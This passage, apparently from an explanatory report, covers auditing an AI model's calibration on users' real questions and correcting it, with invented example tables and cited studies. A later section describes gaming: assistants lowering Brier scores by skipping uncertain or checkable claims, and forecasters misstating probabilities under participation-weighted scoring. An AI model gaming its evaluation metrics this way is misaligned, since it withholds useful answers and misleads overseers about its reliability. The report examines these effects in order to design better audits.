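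Difficulty has to be measured by something other than the assistant's own success, such as how often other models get the question right. Otherwise the "hard" category would consist of the assistant's mistakes, and the assistant would look overconfident there by definition. Reweighting also makes the estimate less precise. If the benchmark has 100 questions of each kind, the weighted result is about as precise as one from 122 equally weighted questions. Weights also can't make up for questions that the benchmark doesn't contain. For example, reweighting a puzzle about a marble in a mug won't show how well an assistant makes predictions about visas.

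The better comparison therefore starts from users' own questions:

1. When the extractor creates a claim record, it also rewrites the claim as a benchmark question, with a criterion and a deadline.
2. The auditor puts this question to the same version of the model in a new conversation and requires a probability. The prompt includes the facts the user supplied and whatever search results the assistant had seen, but leaves out the assistant's reply.
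3. The auditor stores the answer where the resolver can't see it.
4. Once the outcome is known, the auditor scores both probabilities against it.

For the visa, the question would be whether the passport will reach the applicant before the flight on 14 March. The prompt would include the agency's three-week estimate and the application date. Without those facts, the test would measure how well the model guesses with less information than the assistant had.

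The auditor should carry out the second step on the day of the conversation, before the developer replaces the model or news of the outcome appears online. An auditor who starts late needs an archived copy of the model, and saved copies of the pages the assistant read to use instead of a live search.

Both probabilities refer to the same events, so the difference in average overconfidence equals the difference between the two average probabilities. If the assistant averaged 85% in its replies and 79% in benchmark format, it was 6 points more confident in conversation, whatever happens later. The auditor can report this difference within days, and mistakes by the resolver can't affect it. The auditor still needs the outcomes to show which set of probabilities was closer to the truth. Starting with claims that the assistant made in numbers is safest because they need no conversion.

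Adding a few intermediate versions would show where a difference comes from. These results are invented:

| What the model answers | Overconfidence |
|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 15 points |
| Benchmark questions, reweighted to match traffic | 3 points |
| Users' questions in benchmark format | 4 points |
| Users' full conversations, with a probability required | 7 points |
| Users' full conversations, as they happened | 10 points |

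The benchmark's mix of questions added 12 points to its result. In traffic, the conversations added 3 points to the overconfidence, and letting the assistant choose whether and how to express its confidence added another 3. These effects partly offset each other, so the first and last rows alone make the benchmark look like a slightly pessimistic guide to real use. The developer could try to reduce the two effects in traffic by changing the system prompt or the training, but a new benchmark score alone would not reveal them.

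The auditor should compare all the claims together, not just those that the assistant made at 90%. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the 90% group includes claims on which the assistant happened to state an unusually high number. The benchmark answers for that group will be lower on average even if the format has no effect. Asking each benchmark question several times gives a steadier average but doesn't remove this problem, because the original reply is still a single attempt.

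The log also contains questions for which the assistant gave no probability, although a benchmark would have required one. The auditor can also put a random sample of these to the model in benchmark format. If the model is much worse calibrated on them than on the questions for which the assistant gave a probability, the assistant was sparing users poorly calibrated probabilities by leaving them out, and a developer should be careful about training it to give probabilities more often.

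## Reporting the result and acting on it

Outsiders usually can't see the log, so they can judge an audit only by what the auditor publishes. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, want benchmark reports to include calibration figures as standard. One figure would not be enough for a deployed assistant, because an apparent overconfidence of 7 points could come from the assistant, from the resolver's mistakes, or from leaving out the claims that nobody could settle.

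### What to publish

The table summarises an audit of an imaginary assistant, with invented numbers. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals that account for cases where several claims concern the same event.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Assistant | Version 4.1, with a new system prompt from 9 February |
| Conversations | 1,000,000, from 1 January to 31 March 2026 |
| Claims extracted | 14,000 |
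| Clear event, and a deadline within three months | 5,600 |
| Any condition met | 4,480 |
| Outcome known | 1,120 claims about 1,000 events |
| Extraction errors | Misses 30% of claims; loses a condition in 3% of the rest |
| Resolver errors | Accepts 6% of false claims; rejects 2% of true ones |
| Words to numbers | User survey; a published scale changes the overall result by 2 points |
| Average stated probability | 78% |
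| Share that came true | 71% |
| Overconfidence | 7 points (4 to 10) |
| By topic | Public events 4 (0 to 8), travel 10 (4 to 16), health 15 (6 to 24) |
| By horizon | Under a week 5 (1 to 9), longer 8 (4 to 12) |
| Brier score | 0.19, against 0.21 for always stating the base rate |
| Possible share true among all 4,480 claims | 18% to 93% |
| The same, after following up 300 unresolved claims | 61% to 77% |

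The last two rows show how far the result extends beyond the claims that were easy to settle. The auditor has no outcome for 3,360 of the 4,480 claims, so the share that came true could be anywhere from 18% to 93%. That range includes the average stated probability for the whole group, which was also 78%, so for now the 7-point gap describes only the scored claims.

The auditor then picked 300 unresolved claims at random and worked much harder to resolve them. Of these, 190 were true, 80 were false and 30 remained unknown. Even if all 30 were true, at most about 77% of the 4,480 claims came true, after allowing for sampling error. The assistant was therefore probably overconfident on the whole group, though perhaps only slightly. The follow-up doesn't cover claims that the extractor missed or that had no clear deadline.

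The auditor should also publish the analysis plan, dated before the outcomes were known, and list any departures from it. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether the auditor tried several ways of converting "likely" to a number and kept the one that gave the assistant the best score.

### Correcting the stated probabilities

A developer can use the result to build a correction map, which converts each stated probability into the one the assistant should have given. The usual choice is Platt scaling. If *p* is the stated probability and *p*′ the corrected one,

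ln(*p*′ / (1 − *p*′)) = *a* × ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) + *b*.

When *a* is above 1, the map pushes probabilities away from 50%, and when it is below 1, it pulls them towards 50%. Changing *b* moves them all up or down. Mandel and Barnes's correction for the Canadian analysts was this formula with *a* at 2.2 and *b* at zero. An overconfident assistant needs *a* below 1. For example, with *a* at 0.6 and *b* at zero, 90% becomes 79% and 70% becomes 62%.

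The developer should fit the map on one quarter's claims and test it on the next quarter's, and no event should appear in both. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) warns that results may be too optimistic when forecasts about one question appear in both the fitting and the test data. Its method also gives each source of questions its own offset, because the model tended to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on questions about economic data. A single map for all topics could make the forecasts on one of them worse.

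A recalibration map can greatly improve calibration but adds no information about individual claims. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Platt scaling cut the calibration error of four models by a factor of 5 to 11, while their discrimination barely changed.

Small samples are a bigger danger. In *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?*, Zając and Dyrek (2026) asked a model called Jev every week whether the Nasdaq-100 share index would be lower four weeks later. Over 88 weeks, Jev gave an average probability of 48%, but the index fell only 38% of the time. Platt scaling, refitted as outcomes arrived, made the forecasts worse. It started with only 26 outcomes, which contained less information than 26 independent ones because the four-week periods overlapped. A simpler correction moved Jev's average to the long-run frequency of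 four-week falls in the index, which came almost entirely from earlier decades. This cut the expected calibration error from 10 points to 1.5, but Jev still predicted the direction no better than the long-run frequency did.

Other researchers wait for more data. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) makes no correction until 150 questions have resolved.

Correcting words is harder than correcting numbers, because the assistant has to reword its answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* rewrites the hedges in an answer to match the corrected confidence, so an overconfident "very likely" might become "likely".

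### Why a map may fail on the next version

Suppose claims made at 90% came true 80% of the time with the old version, so the developer's map turns 90% into 80%. If the new version is already calibrated at 90%, the map makes those claims underconfident by 10 points. This could easily happen if the developer also trained the new version to be less confident.

Two studies of forecasting systems show that a map can stop helping. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system whose averages of ten forecasts per question stayed too close to 50%. Platt scaling with *a* fixed at √3 (about 1.73) improved its Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) applied the same map to a forecaster built on GPT-5.1, and the score worsened from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Both the system and the questions had changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the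 effect of the model. A developer faces the same uncertainty when a new version attracts different users.

A recalibration map can work less well when only the input changes. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), the calibration error of a small classification model rose from 17 to 26 points when the text was in capitals. A map fitted on the ordinary text reduced the error on the capitalized text to 16.9 points, while one fitted on the capitalized text reduced it to 11.6.

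Refitting may not take many claims. *Pinocchio* (2026) presents a separate tool that estimates how reliable a model's answers are. Refitting the tool for each model on about 100 labelled examples cut its calibration error from 27 points to 5. An auditor could collect that many factual claims within days of a release. Forecasts take longer to resolve, so a new version may be in use for months before anyone can test the map on that version's long-range claims.

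### Training on resolved outcomes

The developer can also train the assistant itself with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at a task and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Here the task is to make a forecast, which is scored against what later happened.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained the open model Qwen3-32B on 5,120 yes-or-no questions generated from news articles. For each question, the model made four forecasts using only information available at the time, from July 2024 to January 2025. A second model, which never saw the forecasts, looked up the outcomes, and the logarithmic score served as the reward. Both tests used predictions dated February 2025 or later:

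| Test | Brier score before | After | Calibration error before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 293 Metaculus questions | 0.247 | 0.179 | 21.8 points | 10.4 points |
| 500 generated questions | 0.243 | 0.198 | 17.3 points | 6.0 points |

The untrained model was hardly better than answering 50% every time. After training, it also beat Qwen3-235B, a model seven times its size, which scored 0.211 on the Metaculus questions.

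In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model, GLM-4.5-Air, to search for evidence as well as to forecast. They used 1,028 Polymarket events and had the model forecast most of them on several dates, which gave 3,965 tasks. Its Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626 on 230 later events, and from 0.612 to 0.528 on a second benchmark, FutureX. These scores add up the squared errors for every possible answer, so they are higher than scores for yes-or-no questions. A forecast that spread the probability evenly over the answers would have scored 0.771 on the 230 events.

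To find the source of the improvement, Ye and colleagues gave both versions of the model the same articles. The trained version scored better by about 0.06. The articles it had chosen improved the scores of four different readers by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the gain therefore came from turning evidence into better probabilities.

They also found a fault in a common training method, which divides each reward by the spread of rewards among attempts at the same question. That spread depends on which outcome occurred, so the division gives some outcomes too much weight. In their tests, the division made the probabilities too extreme but left accuracy about the same, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

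It is still unclear how much of this a correction map could achieve with fewer resources. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) calls for a comparison of the two approaches with equal data and computing power. Turtel and colleagues compared training against prompting and against combining several forecasts, but not against a map.

Neither study trained on an assistant's conversations with users. Training on them would add a risk, because some forecasts change their own outcomes. If encouraging a student raises the chance of a pass, the training would reward confident encouragement as well as good forecasting. Turtel and colleagues did not test this effect. The developer would also have to keep the claims used for training out of the next audit.

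### Assistants that avoid checkable claims

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty on a given question, but an assistant has some choice over which claims it makes. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that a forecaster who wants a low average Brier score should skip uncertain questions even when they know the exact probabilities. Someone with an average of 0.09 should skip every question with a probability between 10% and 90%. If the true probability is 80%, forecasting 80% gives an expected score of 0.16, which would raise the average.

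Suppose users ask two assistants the same 1,000 questions. The first answers only the 50 on which it is 99% sure. The second gives the same 50 answers and also answers the other 950, half at 80% and half at 20%. Both are perfectly calibrated. The first has a Brier score of 0.01 and the second 0.15, although the second is far more useful.

The auditor should therefore publish, for each topic, how often the assistant gives a probability when users ask for a prediction. The breakdown matters because training a model to match the detail of its answers to its confidence may produce vaguer answers about less documented people and regions, as *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) acknowledges.

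A second test is to draw a fixed set of users' questions, put them to every assistant being compared, and score every question, including any left unanswered. Sempere and Lawsen suggest either requiring an answer to every question or filling the gaps with the median of other people's forecasts. An auditor could instead use 50% or a base rate from earlier data. If each unanswered question counts as a forecast of 50%, the first assistant's score rises from 0.01 to 0.24, and the second's stays at 0.15.

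Rewarding participation in other ways can give forecasters a reason to misstate their probabilities. Some forecasting platforms multiplied a forecaster's score by the share of the question's lifetime during which they had a forecast in place. Sempere and Lawsen give the example of a question that closes after two weeks if an event with a 10% chance happens then, and otherwise stays open for a year. The first two weeks make up the forecaster's whole score if the event happens but a twenty-sixth of it if it doesn't, so the best strategy is to forecast 74% during those weeks.

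The third test counts vague answers to answerable questions. "It depends on the consulate" is a reasonable reply if nobody could say more, but an evasion if the published waiting times would support an estimate. To tell the difference, the auditor can give a second model the same information and see whether its estimates beat the base rate on questions of that kind. The auditor should count a reply as no answer if it is too broad to help, such as "You'll get your passport eventually" when the user asked about a flight on 14 March.

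A model that hedges more often does not necessarily have better judgment. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so about three-quarters of the wrong answers were not hedged.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that tests that count only correct answers reward guessing, because a guess may be right while "I don't know" always scores zero. On SimpleQA, o4-mini answered almost everything, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined the other 52%. o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, but if each wrong answer loses a point, it scores −51 per 100 questions and the newer model scores −4. OpenAI wants the main benchmarks to penalise confident errors more than expressions of uncertainty. Too heavy a penalty would encourage assistants to answer only when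 they are 99% sure, so a report should give the commitment rate alongside the error rate.

### Who could run the audit

| | Access | Independence | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Logs, old model versions and system prompts | Low, since it can withhold a bad result | Staff time and secure storage |
| Outside evaluator | Whatever the developer allows | Higher, if it can publish without approval | Privacy review, secure access and resolving claims |
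| User group | Members' own conversations and outcomes | High | Recruitment and members' time |

A user group would have far fewer conversations, but its members know the outcomes. If 500 members donated 400 conversations each, those 200,000 conversations would produce about 200 scored claims at the invented rates used earlier. Those rates assume that 25% of outcomes are available. If members could supply 75%, the total would be about 600. Members who join because the assistant misled them would make the sample unrepresentative.

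Builders of forecasting bots already do a small version of this work. Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026), in *Programming Prescience*, interviewed 15 people whose bots had won prizes in recent tournaments. These builders have their own logs, and the tournament organisers write precise questions and settle the outcomes, so the builders avoid most of an auditor's difficulties. Even so, they did most of their checking while developing the bot. Afterwards, they mainly looked at forecasts that seemed odd. Checking only those would miss a bot whose 80% forecasts come true 70% of the time. One builder did go back through the logs after a season's questions had resolved, and used AI to summarise the bot's strengths and possible improvements.

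Cost was one obstacle. A builder who tested a bot on past questions paid about $1 per question for runs of 30 to 100, and called the results "really noisy". If 100 questions are spread evenly over five confidence levels, each level has only 20, and the standard error at the 80% level is about 9 percentage points. Another builder said that adjusting a bot without much data could do more harm than good.

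The developer could extract and store the claims, the evaluator could resolve a random sample and calculate the results, and volunteers could report their own outcomes. Before anyone knows those outcomes, the developer should agree in writing that the evaluator can publish the results, whatever they are.
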